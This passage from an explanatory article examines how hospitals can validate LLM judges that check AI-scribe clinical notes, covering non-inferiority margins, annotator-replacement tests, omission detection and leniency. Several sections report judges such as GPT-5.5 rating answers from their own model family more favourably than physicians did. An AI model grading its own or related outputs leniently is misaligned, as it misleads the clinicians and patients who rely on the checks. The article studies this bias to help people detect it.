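This test needs more drafts than most studies of checkers have used. Suppose the checker and the clinician are equally good, and only one of them catches the problem in 20% of unsafe drafts. A trial then needs about 160 unsafe drafts for an 80% chance of showing that the checker is non-inferior within a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 630 for a margin of 5 points. If one draft in five is unsafe, clinicians would have to label roughly 800 drafts for the 10-point margin and 3,100 for the 5-point margin.

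Drug regulators have used this method for decades. The European Medicines Agency asks for the whole two-sided 95% interval to lie on the right side of the margin, which is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. Some studies use a one-sided 5% test, which is easier to pass.

### MedFactEval: three facts, ten models and seven physicians

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, by Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, reports one of the few non-inferiority tests of an automated checker for clinical text. MedFactEval checks whether an AI-written discharge summary includes the facts that matter most. The study used the records of 30 patients who had spent 2 to 14 days in general medical wards at Stanford.

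For each patient, one or more senior physicians read the original, human-written discharge summary and chose three *key facts* that any good summary must include. A language model could suggest candidates for them to edit or discard. Of the 90 facts, 46 were diagnoses and 36 were changes in treatment. Only 5 were follow-up actions, such as a return visit to remove a skin cancer.

A jury of ten language models then read each AI-written summary. Each decided whether a key fact was present and gave a short reason, and the jury's verdict was the majority answer. Seven physicians independently answered the same yes-or-no question, and their majority answer became the reference standard. To measure how well a single physician does, the team compared each of the seven with the majority of the other six and averaged the results. The team set a margin of 10 points of kappa in advance.

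The jury judged two sets of summaries, written by versions of the same drafting system built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1:

| | GPT-4o summaries | DeepSeek-R1 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's kappa | 81% | 75% |
| Single physician's kappa | 67% | about 73% |
| Difference | 15 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | −1 to 29 | −11 to 15 |
| P for non-inferiority, main text | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

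For the GPT-4o summaries, the whole interval lies well above −10, which is convincing evidence that the jury was non-inferior to a single physician at this task. The study did not show that the jury was better, despite its 15-point lead, because the interval includes zero.

#### The second result

The figures for the DeepSeek-R1 summaries contradict each other. The lower limit of the interval is −11, which is beyond the margin of −10, and a P value below 0.001 cannot go with such an interval. A rough calculation gives a more plausible value:

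- A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors. This one spans 26 points, so one standard error is about 6.6 points.
- The estimate of 2 points lies 12 points above the margin, or 1.8 standard errors.
- The one-sided P value is therefore about 0.035.

The main text of *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* is almost certainly wrong about the jury's P value. The chart in the supplement gives a value of about 0.04, and its caption has "P < 0.05". The paper has a similar error elsewhere, where a caption gives P < 0.001 for a cheaper jury of three models but the chart above it gives 0.030.

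On these summaries, the jury passes a one-sided test at 5%, because the corresponding 90% interval runs from about −9 to 13, but it fails the stricter standard that the European Medicines Agency applies to drugs.

The jury also had a small advantage, because its reference came from seven physicians and each physician's came from six. A majority of seven makes fewer mistakes than a majority of six, which can tie, so an equally good rater will match it more often. The size of this effect depends on how the physicians err. The larger panel adds about 1.5 points to kappa, most of the jury's 2-point lead, if each physician is right 87.5% of the time, their mistakes are independent, half the facts are present, and a coin toss settles ties. Without those 1.5 points, the P value would be about 0.06, and the jury would fail even the easier test. Its result on the GPT-4o summaries would hold after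 the same correction.

The team could fix this without new data by scoring the jury against the same six physicians each time. Until then, MedFactEval has one clear pass and one borderline result.

#### What the jury had to do

The study does make a good case for using a jury. The full jury passed the 5% test on both the GPT-4o and the DeepSeek-R1 summaries. Only two of the ten models passed on their own on the GPT-4o summaries, and none did on the DeepSeek-R1 summaries.

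But the task was easier than most checking, because the jury was given the facts to look for and had to find them only in a short text, not in the patient's record. The comparison with physicians did not cover fabrications or facts that nobody had chosen. MedFactEval can also flag summaries that contradict a key fact, but the team did not test that function against the seven physicians. In one case, it flagged a summary that presented a switch between two blood thinners, fondaparinux and apixaban, as a new prescription.

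Grolleau and colleagues plan to have clinicians choose a few critical facts for each of their own patients, so that the jury can immediately check the draft against those facts. The test suits that use well, but it does not support a broader claim that the jury reviews discharge summaries as well as a physician.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

MedFactEval's comparison produces one average, which may hide large differences between physicians. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares the model with each person separately. It needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items. Applied to clinicians and a checker, it works like this:

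1. **Leave one clinician out.** The others serve as the reference, with all their individual labels instead of a majority vote.
2. **Measure closeness on every draft.** The checker's score is the share of the remaining clinicians who gave the same label. The left-out clinician gets a score in the same way.
3. **Count the wins.** The checker's *advantage probability* is the share of drafts on which it scored at least as well as the clinician. The clinician's is the reverse, and ties count for both.
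4. **Apply a discount.** A *cost-benefit term*, written ε, comes off the clinician's advantage probability, because clinicians cost more than software.
5. **Test the difference.** The checker beats this clinician if its advantage probability is significantly higher than the clinician's after the discount.
6. **Repeat for every clinician.** The test corrects for the number of comparisons, and the checker passes if it beats at least half of the clinicians.

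The size of the discount, ε, can change the result. Suppose that, of 100 drafts, the checker and a clinician are equally close to the clinician's colleagues on 76, the clinician is closer on 16, and the checker is closer on 8. The advantage probability is 0.92 for the clinician and 0.84 for the checker. With ε at 0.2, the checker's probability has to be significantly above 0.72, and it is (P is about 0.008). The checker wins, even though the clinician was closer twice as often when the two differed. With ε at 0.1, the threshold is 0.82 and P rises to about 0.34, so the checker doesn't win.

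Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that experts are expensive and reliable, so replacing them saves more. This is sensible for labelling research data but the wrong way round for patient safety, since it gives the checker the largest allowance where human judgment is most valuable. They accept that any value can be justified and that the consequences of mistakes should count, so a hospital could choose a much smaller ε. The choice is likely to decide the outcome, since in their experiments nearly all models passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05.

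#### When one label dominates

The test can favour a model that gives everything the same high score. In one of the ten datasets, people rated machine-written summaries and gave 89% of them the top score for consistency. The small model Mistral-7B also gave mostly top scores, and it passed on consistency with an advantage probability of 0.87, compared with around 0.45 for the other models. But across all the qualities rated in that dataset, its scores barely correlated with people's (0.12).

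A checker that approves every draft could benefit in the same way if unsafe drafts are rare. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. A hospital could also run the test only on drafts that contain a serious error.

#### Trying many set-ups

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) used the test to decide whether language models could grade students' answers in medicine and economics. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But the researchers tried an average of 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of the 5,787 total passed.

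The 90 out of 103 is an estimate of what is possible with the best choice for every criterion, and the researchers present it as an upper limit. A developer who tries 56 set-ups and reports the best one will sometimes pass by luck. The remedy is to choose the set-up on one batch of drafts and test it on another.

### When clinicians label different drafts

The Alternative Annotator Test analyzes each clinician's labels across many drafts, so it requires a record of who gave which label and about 30 labels from each person. A busy hospital may not have such data. It might instead have three labels on each of 100 drafts, from 60 clinicians who each reviewed five drafts between appointments.

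Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, proposed a version for this situation. Instead of following individuals, it asks whether a group of raters still agrees as well when a model takes one of the places:

1. Draw a random sample of drafts from the set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all.
2. For each draft, pick three clinicians' labels at random.
3. Make a second version in which the checker's label replaces one of the three.
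4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both versions and take the difference.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The checker passes if the loss of agreement stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin adapts to the task. By default it is 10% of the clinicians' own disagreement:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha)

Replacing one clinician with the checker may increase the group's disagreement by at most 10%. If the clinicians' alpha is 0.90, it may therefore fall by no more than 0.01, and if it is 0.60, by no more than 0.04. This gives a checker little leeway where clinicians agree, whereas a fixed margin such as MedFactEval's allows the same loss on clear questions as on debatable ones. Because the checker is in two of the three pairs in each group, it can disagree with clinicians about 15% more than they disagree with one another.

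In simulations where the right answers were known, the new test accepted more of the models that outperformed the people than the older test did, at any given risk of accepting a model that was worse. It accepted 88% of the better models with 100 items and 98% with 200, while accepting fewer than 5% of the worse ones.

Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets, none of them clinical notes. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. One dataset of photographs had known correct answers. Of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person on that dataset, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

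#### Where the test breaks down

The margin grows with disagreement, so the test becomes meaningless when people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

That rules out some sets of clinical drafts. Two clinicians can agree on 90 of 100 drafts and have an alpha of only 0.12, as in the earlier example where each called six drafts unsafe. If a hospital's drafts are mostly safe, it would first have to add more unsafe ones to the sample or write clearer rules.

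The test also compares the checker with a typical member of the whole group. If 50 GPs and 10 pharmacists label the drafts, a checker could pass by agreeing with the GPs while missing drug errors that only the pharmacists notice. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per draft from each group.

### Who sets the margin

A wide margin helps the developer, so the people accountable for missed errors should choose the margin instead and record it before the trial. At a hospital, they might include the clinical safety lead, some of the clinicians who sign the drafts, and patients' representatives. According to the European Medicines Agency, a margin needs both a clinical and a statistical justification, and no single rule fits every situation. The agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*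 (2025) is a draft replacement for that advice, and consultation on it closed in May 2026. Both documents concern medicines, but the same principle applies to checkers.

Expressing the margin in missed errors is helpful. If clinicians catch 800 of every 1,000 unsafe drafts, a margin of 10 percentage points allows a checker that catches 700. The number of missed drafts would rise from 200 to 300, a 50% increase. That may be acceptable for misplaced headings, but it would be hard to accept for wrong doses.

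A margin in kappa does not translate into missed errors. Here are a clinician and a checker reviewing 100 drafts, 20 of them unsafe:

| | Clinician | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts flagged | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Safe drafts flagged | 8 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Raw agreement with the reference | 88% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The checker's kappa is 6 points lower than the clinician's, well within a margin of 10, but the checker misses twice as many unsafe drafts. It also raises fewer false alarms, which offsets most of the effect of those misses on kappa. A hospital should therefore set one margin for sensitivity to serious errors and a separate limit on false alarms.

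*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) measures serious errors separately from average agreement. A jury of three models scored diagnoses for 300 patients in South African public hospitals against the conclusions of expert panels. A second set of clinicians rescored 30 of the diagnoses using only the information the jury had, so their scores can be fairly compared with the jury's. The team counted how often each rater scored a diagnosis that the expert panel considered dangerous as much safer than the panel had.

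The jury made this error in 4.2% of dangerous cases and the second clinicians in 16.7%. The difference is encouraging, but the clinicians' rate is based on at most two errors among about a dozen dangerous diagnoses, so one fewer error would have halved it. The jury's average scores were also lower than the experts', so its low error rate may come partly from scoring everything harshly.

### Which clinicians, and how much time they have

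"A single clinician" could be a trainee, a specialist or the GP who saw the patient. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with weak people, and ask researchers to report who those people were and how well they agreed. A model can also match a lenient clinician but fall short of a strict one.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four LLM judges decided whether 50 AI answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 approved 17 answers that this clinician had rejected. Accepting an answer when at least two of the four judges approved it reduced that number only to 16. Requiring all four to approve reduced it to 8 or 9, about the same as using the best single judge. The sample is small, but it suggests that when judges share a tendency to be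 lenient, the voting rule can matter more than the number of judges.

Results can also differ by criterion. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared how five models and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria, so a hospital should test each type of error separately.

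The time clinicians are given also matters, because expert raters work far more slowly than clinicians do at sign-off. Testing clinicians at their normal speed shows how much the hospital's current review finds, and giving them plenty of time shows how much a thorough review would find.

The most useful trial compares the checker with two groups of clinicians. One group reviews the drafts during an ordinary clinic, with the usual interruptions. The other reviews the same drafts with the source open and no time limit. If the checker matches only the first group, the hospital can say that it performs as well as current sign-off, but not that it performs as well as an expert.

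### When an average clinician is too low a bar

Suppose three clinicians catch 90%, 80% and 55% of serious errors, for an average of 75%. With a margin of 10 points, a checker that catches 66% could pass if it were tested on enough drafts. Patients whose drafts the best clinician used to check would be much worse off. The Alternative Annotator Test has a similar weakness, because a checker can pass while losing to almost half of the clinicians. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold where the stakes are high.

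Three clinicians who each miss a fifth of errors will miss partly different ones, and a colleague may notice the problem later, but a checker with a blind spot will miss the same kind of error in every draft in the hospital. Using a jury of models only partly protects against this. In the South African study, at least one of the three models made a severe error in eight cases, and in five of those at least two models made it.

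Matching a clinician may not be the right goal for a hospital that plans to keep clinician review. If a clinician and a checker each catch 50 of 100 omissions, they could catch the same 50, and the checker would add nothing, or they could each catch a different 50 and find all 100 together. A non-inferiority test would have the same result in both cases, so the trial should report how many serious errors the checker caught that the clinician missed.

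A hospital that wants to replace some clinician review has good reason to ask for more than non-inferiority. It could require *superiority*, meaning that the whole interval for the difference lies above zero. MedFactEval's jury narrowly misses that standard even in its better result, where the interval starts at −1. The equivalent in the Alternative Annotator Test is to set ε to zero and score everyone against known correct answers.

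Known answers matter because expert labels can be wrong. In the South African study, an expert panel rated one diagnosis as dangerous because it appeared to leave out tuberculosis, but tuberculosis was on the list. If a model read the list correctly and rated the diagnosis as safe, the study's rules would count that rating as a severe error.

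## Test the checker on the errors it will meet in use

A checker can do well in validation and still miss most errors in daily use if the mix of errors is different. Suppose it catches 90% of fabrications and wrong values but only 20% of omissions. If one error in ten in the test set is an omission, it catches 83% of all errors. If a hospital then uses it with an AI scribe like one of the two that Biro tested, where omissions made up 83% of the errors, it catches 32%.

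A checker can also fail because it judges some criteria badly, approves too much, favours text from its own model family, or has limits that were set using test errors easier to catch than real ones. An overall score can hide any of these weaknesses, so each needs a separate test.

### Judges struggle to notice what is missing

To find out whether a checker detects omissions, an evaluator needs notes from which a particular fact is definitely missing. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues made such notes in four steps:

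1. **List the facts.** A language model extracted the facts from each transcript without seeing the note, and other models audited the list. In a blind check on consultations the team had scripted, the lists that passed the audit contained 646 of the 650 facts the human writers had noted.
2. **Repair the note.** The team corrected the existing note until it matched the list.
3. **Remove one fact.** This produced a pair of notes that differed only in that fact.
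4. **Confirm the removal.** A panel of models checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

The panel rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read well. Clinical notes repeat themselves, and about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. The team therefore included partial omissions too. In the ramipril consultation, where the man stopped taking the drug last Friday, they might look like this:

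| What remains in the note | Example | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No mention that he stopped the drug | 150 |
| A fragment | "Since last Friday", without what changed | 86 |
| A restatement elsewhere | Missing from the history, but the plan reads "Review in two weeks, off ramipril" | 57 |

Another 202 pairs had a false statement added or a true one altered. The team ran eight versions of an LLM judge, all built on the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

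A judge that guessed would rate the flawed note below the intact one in half the pairs, counting each tie as half a pair. The eight versions did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

In daily use, a judge has no intact copy of the note to compare with, so it is more useful to measure how often it flags notes with an omission and how often it flags complete ones. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Another version flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32.1% of complete ones.

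Rewording the instructions helped only a little. The team tested a judge that their employer, Composo, uses in production. Its prompt included a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. Every version flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

The choice of model also affected detection. When the team retried two prompts with a Gemini model as the judge, one of them detected about 20% of the omissions and flagged fewer than 4% of complete notes. Gemini was still far better at detecting added or altered content.

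#### Why a list of facts helps

A judge can check a statement in a note by looking for support in the transcript, but an omission gives it no statement to check. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which language models received an original document and an edited copy. The models found most insertions but did far worse on deletions. They improved when the researchers marked where text was missing, but a checker would have to find the omissions in a note before it could mark them.

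The solution that worked was to replace "Is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as "Does the note record that the patient stopped ramipril?" The team built a pipeline that does this:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
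4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The team also found a prompt that has the model follow much the same procedure in a single request. A program that rewrites prompts had produced it, but it worked only when the model could reason before answering.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges on pairs | 8.3% | 6.5% | Not compared here |
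| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it directly instead of searching the whole transcript, as they must when the single prompt gives only a score.

The list alone explains only part of the improvement. On 131 omission pairs set aside for a final test, the team added one ingredient at a time:

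| What the judge received and returned | Flawed note rated lower |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 57% |
| One overall score, with the list of facts | 63% |
| One overall score, with more reasoning | 67% |
| One overall score, with both | 70% |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 79% |

Two of the middle rows come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. But the gain from separate verdicts is too large to dismiss. It arises because losing one fact barely changes the overall score of a note that should contain 38. Complete notes covered an average of 95.3% of the facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%.

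The pipeline may have had an unfair advantage because it works much like the method the team used to build the test. A separate fact-by-fact method with different prompts did about as well on the pairs, which partly answers this concern. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and a simple judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. But the physician was a co-author, and nobody outside the team has confirmed that a clinician would want the planted omissions corrected.

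#### What stays undetected

Even the single prompt missed 63% of the notes with an omission, including about four in ten of those that omitted a critical fact. It flagged notes less often when more of the fact remained. It caught 53% of the notes from which the fact had disappeared entirely, 28% of those that kept a fragment, and 7% of those that restated the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes that restated the fact.

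Some of these notes may be acceptable, since a reader could still find the fact. However, in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading. If an allergy appears only in the plan, a prescriber who checks the allergy section will miss it. A hospital that requires certain facts in certain sections should have its checker search each of those sections separately. Fox and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

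Looking for missing facts also does little to reveal invented ones, because an invented fact does not remove a real one. In pairs with added or altered content, the pipeline's coverage score ranked the flawed note lower only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the single prompt. A hospital using the coverage score would need a second checker for fabrications.

These detection rates may be no worse than a clinician's. In the earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages without a source document caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions. Other studies they found report human detection rates as high as 92%, but on easier tasks. Fox and colleagues did not have clinicians review the same notes, so we don't know how clinicians would compare.

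To test whether a checker detects omissions, a hospital should remove one important fact from each of a set of correct notes, run the checker on both versions, and compare how often it flags each. If it flags both equally often, it isn't detecting the omissions.

### A good average can hide a weak criterion

Studies of LLM judges usually report good agreement with experts. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies and found a median raw agreement of 0.83 and a median Cohen's kappa of 0.78. These medians come from only 13 and 10 studies, because the others did not report comparable figures.

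The range is more informative than the median. Raw agreement ran from 0.66, for a judge matching medical terms using four labels, to 0.96, for a jury scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Neither task resembles checking a visit note, so a hospital can't assume its own checker will reach the median of 0.83.

The figure also depends on the reference and the measure. One judge's agreement dropped from 0.83 to 0.51 when it had to match the majority of experts. Another study in the review reported a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 for the same labels.

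Performance can also drop sharply on altered material. In one of the reviewed studies, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 on the original medical concepts to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had changed. A test set made up mostly of correct text would not have revealed this weakness.

#### Two studies with opposite results

Croxford, Gao and colleagues reported one of the strongest results for LLM judges. Their judge, described in the 2025 preprint *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, used a nine-quality questionnaire and reached an ICC of 0.82 with clinicians. They also tried the method on a different task, summarising patients' diagnoses from another record system. According to *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, the method transferred to this task without retraining.

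Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results in *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, the study of answers to health workers' questions in Rwanda. They counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion only if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average on a five-point scale. The best single judge met this standard on four of the eleven criteria, a jury weighted to match the clinicians met it on five, and a jury with equal weights met it on one.

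The two studies are compatible. An overall measure of agreement can be high even if a judge is consistently wrong about one or two qualities, whereas Williams and colleagues tested each criterion separately. The tasks also differed. Croxford and colleagues gave their judge the patient's notes and a questionnaire designed for summaries, while the judges in Rwanda needed local clinical knowledge that was not in their simple prompt.

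Better instructions might have narrowed the gap. In *Artificial Authority*, a GPT-4o judge scored answers to medical questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error was 1.20 points with the initial prompt, 0.94 after the researchers added examples, and 0.62 after they added detailed scoring guidelines.

None of the automated judges in the Rwanda study was useful for assessing demographic bias. They gave almost all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score on this criterion, although the clinicians disagreed about whether some answers were biased. If a hospital averaged this criterion with ten others, the overall score would hide this failure.

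The judges also penalized missing content more than unnecessary content, which seems to be the reverse of what Fox and colleagues found. This is probably because a model can use general medical knowledge to infer what a good answer to a common question should include, whereas it has to find in the transcript that a particular patient stopped taking ramipril. Success at judging whether answers are complete is therefore weak evidence that a checker will detect omissions in notes.

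For each criterion, a hospital's test set therefore needs enough drafts that clinicians marked down on it.

### Leniency and shared blind spots

A checker that is too lenient lets unsafe drafts through, and a jury may be too lenient as well. The best recent evidence comes from studies in which judges assessed answers to medical questions, not clinical notes. Checkers of notes could have the same problems, though perhaps to a different degree.

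*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, published in July 2026, tested whether models noticed that they lacked information. The researcher deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would ask for the missing details or express uncertainty. Two independent clinicians and the same four models then judged 50 of the replies.

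One clinician approved 52% of the replies and the other 70%. The four models approved between 66% and 84%. All were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. Some of the apparent leniency therefore depends on which clinician is right. Many of the deletions also cut a word in half, which may have made the missing text unusually obvious.

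More worryingly, the judges often made the same mistakes. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies. Of those 24, GPT-5.5 approved 17, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 16, Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 12 and Grok 4.3 approved 9. All four approved the same 8, compared with about 2 expected if their errors had been independent. Of the replies the more lenient clinician rejected, all four approved the same 5, compared with about 1 expected.

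All four models approved 31 replies, but the stricter clinician agreed with only 74% of those approvals. This sample is small, but a hospital can do the same calculation with its own jury. It should count the unsafe drafts that every member approved and compare that count with the number expected if the members' mistakes were independent.

Judges can be harsh as well as lenient. In the study from Rwanda, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more generously than the clinicians on eight of the eleven criteria, while GPT-5 scored more harshly on eight. Averaging a lenient judge and a harsh one can bring the overall score close to the clinicians' without making the scores for individual drafts more accurate. The five judges also agreed with one another (average kappa 0.53) much more than with the clinicians (0.22), so agreement among judges is weak evidence that their scores are right.

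#### Judges that favour their own answers

A hospital might use the same company's models to write drafts and to check them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) shows why this is risky. In the study, 149 US physicians compared anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool.

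The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities they assessed, including accuracy. When the three general-purpose models made the same comparisons, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians had. The team used *Kendall's tau* to measure how well each judge's ranking matched the physicians'. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

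| Judge | Kendall's tau with physicians | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 of 6 |
| Jury | −0.067 | 2.8 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 of 6 |

The last column converts tau into the average number of pairs each judge ranked in the same order as the physicians. The jury did worse than Gemini or Claude alone, so combining the models did not cancel out the bias.

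These results call for some caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and its own product ranked first, although this matters less for a comparison between judges. GPT-5.5's answers were also shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers higher for accuracy and completeness. GPT-5.5 may therefore have favoured its own answers because they were short. The result for a hospital would be similar either way, because a checker with the same preferences as the model that wrote the draft will find less to criticise.

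Other studies also suggest that models favour their own answers. In the missing-information study, GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards all replies, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 16 percentage points to 11. The remaining gap could be due to chance in a sample this small, but the tendency for models to favour their own replies was clearer across all four models. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers to German exam-style questions more favourably than models from other families did.

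*Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues) also found that judges' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which model had written the answers. A validation result for one model's drafts may therefore not hold after the vendor switches to another model. This can be tested by having several models draft notes for the same consultations, then seeing whether the checker misses more errors than other checkers do in drafts from its own model family.

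#### Giving a verdict without enough evidence

In the German study, both the physicians and the LLM judges could decline to judge an answer, but seven of the nine LLM judges did so in at most 0.51% of cases.

This matters for notes because recordings are often unclear. A hospital can test for this by including recordings with missing or unintelligible answers and counting how often the checker treats a definite statement as supported.

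### Planted errors and natural errors

Most researchers test checkers on *injected* errors, which they plant in drafts. Aali and colleagues did this, and so did Fox and colleagues for their omission test. Planting errors is efficient because the evaluator knows what is wrong and can produce plenty of rare but dangerous mistakes. *Natural* errors are those scribes make in ordinary use. Finding them takes much more work, and reviewers never know whether they have found them all.

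Planted errors are often easier to interpret because a test note usually has only one error, whereas a real note may have several omissions, some trivial and some debatable. Fox and colleagues measured the difference by running their methods on 261 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. The audit's panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174.

| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
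|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Best simple judge, original threshold | 29.9% | 9.8% |

With their original settings, both fact-listing methods detected about twice as many omissions as in the planted test, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- to eightfold. The single prompt, which flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, illustrates why. Its rule worked in the planted test because more than 90% of the complete notes scored 10, but only 56% of the real notes that the panel had cleared scored 10.

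After the team used the real notes to set a stricter threshold, the single prompt raised fewer false alarms, but its detection rate fell to 32.2%. Its advantage over the simple judge was now mostly its lower false alarm rate. No tested setting of the pipeline kept false alarms below 10% on real notes.

Some of those false alarms were probably real omissions. The panel applied a strict standard and rejected most candidate omissions, so a note it cleared could still be incomplete. When a checker flags a cleared note, a clinician should review the flag before counting it as a false alarm.

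The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named the same missing fact as the panel. The team matched the facts by their wording, so the 34 is approximate. It is still the best evidence for the pipeline, because it suggests that the pipeline was finding the actual problems and not just flagging weak notes.

A hospital therefore needs to test the checker on both planted errors and natural drafts. It can use planted errors to learn whether the checker can detect a particular type of mistake at all, and natural drafts to learn how often the checker will raise an alarm and where to set the threshold.

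### A test set a hospital could build

The following plan is for a hospital that wants to check visit notes from an AI scribe. The sizes are a reasonable starting point, not a standard.

| Part | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural drafts | 300 consecutive drafts from the hospital's own clinics | Real errors and false alarms |
| Planted omissions | 100 pairs, half with the fact gone and half with it only in the wrong section | Whether the checker notices missing or misplaced facts |
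| Other planted errors | 50 pairs each for fabrications, wrong values and misstated certainty | Detection of each type |
| Several generators | 50 consultations, each drafted by three models from different companies | Favouritism and dependence on one writing style |
| Unclear sources | 30 drafts based on recordings with inaudible or missing answers | Approval without evidence |

For the natural drafts, two clinicians should list the errors independently before they see the checker's flags. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 30 omissions, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so they missed about 4. The real number missed is probably higher, because an omission that one clinician overlooks is often hard for the other to see too. A third clinician should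 review any flag that matches neither list.

To plant an omission, a clinician corrects a natural draft so that it contains every critical fact, then deletes every mention of one of those facts. A colleague confirms that the fact is missing and that the note still reads naturally. Clinicians should grade the importance of each fact using a written guide. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade facts without a guide, the models' agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a guide.

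The hospital should use part of the set to adjust prompts and thresholds and keep the rest for the final test. All versions of a consultation should go in the same part, so that the checker isn't tuned on material that appears again in the final test. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, divided 300 medical cases this way, using 110 to calibrate their judge and 190 for the evaluation.

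Skipping this test can make a useless change look like progress. When Fox and colleagues used software to try to improve their fact checker's prompt, the new prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations they used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

The results should show each type of error separately, with the flag rate for the intact versions alongside. These figures are invented:

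| Planted error | Flawed notes flagged | Intact versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Omission, fact gone | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Omission, fact in the wrong section | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The checker in this example catches most fabrications and some complete omissions but hardly responds to misplaced facts, so its combined detection rate of 47% would be misleading for all three error types. The sample size for each type also matters. If a checker catches 40 of 100 planted omissions, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 31% to 50%, but if it catches 10 of 25, the interval widens to about 23% to 59%.

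With results like these, the hospital could use the checker to look for fabrications. Clinicians would still have to check the allergy, medication and follow-up sections against the source.

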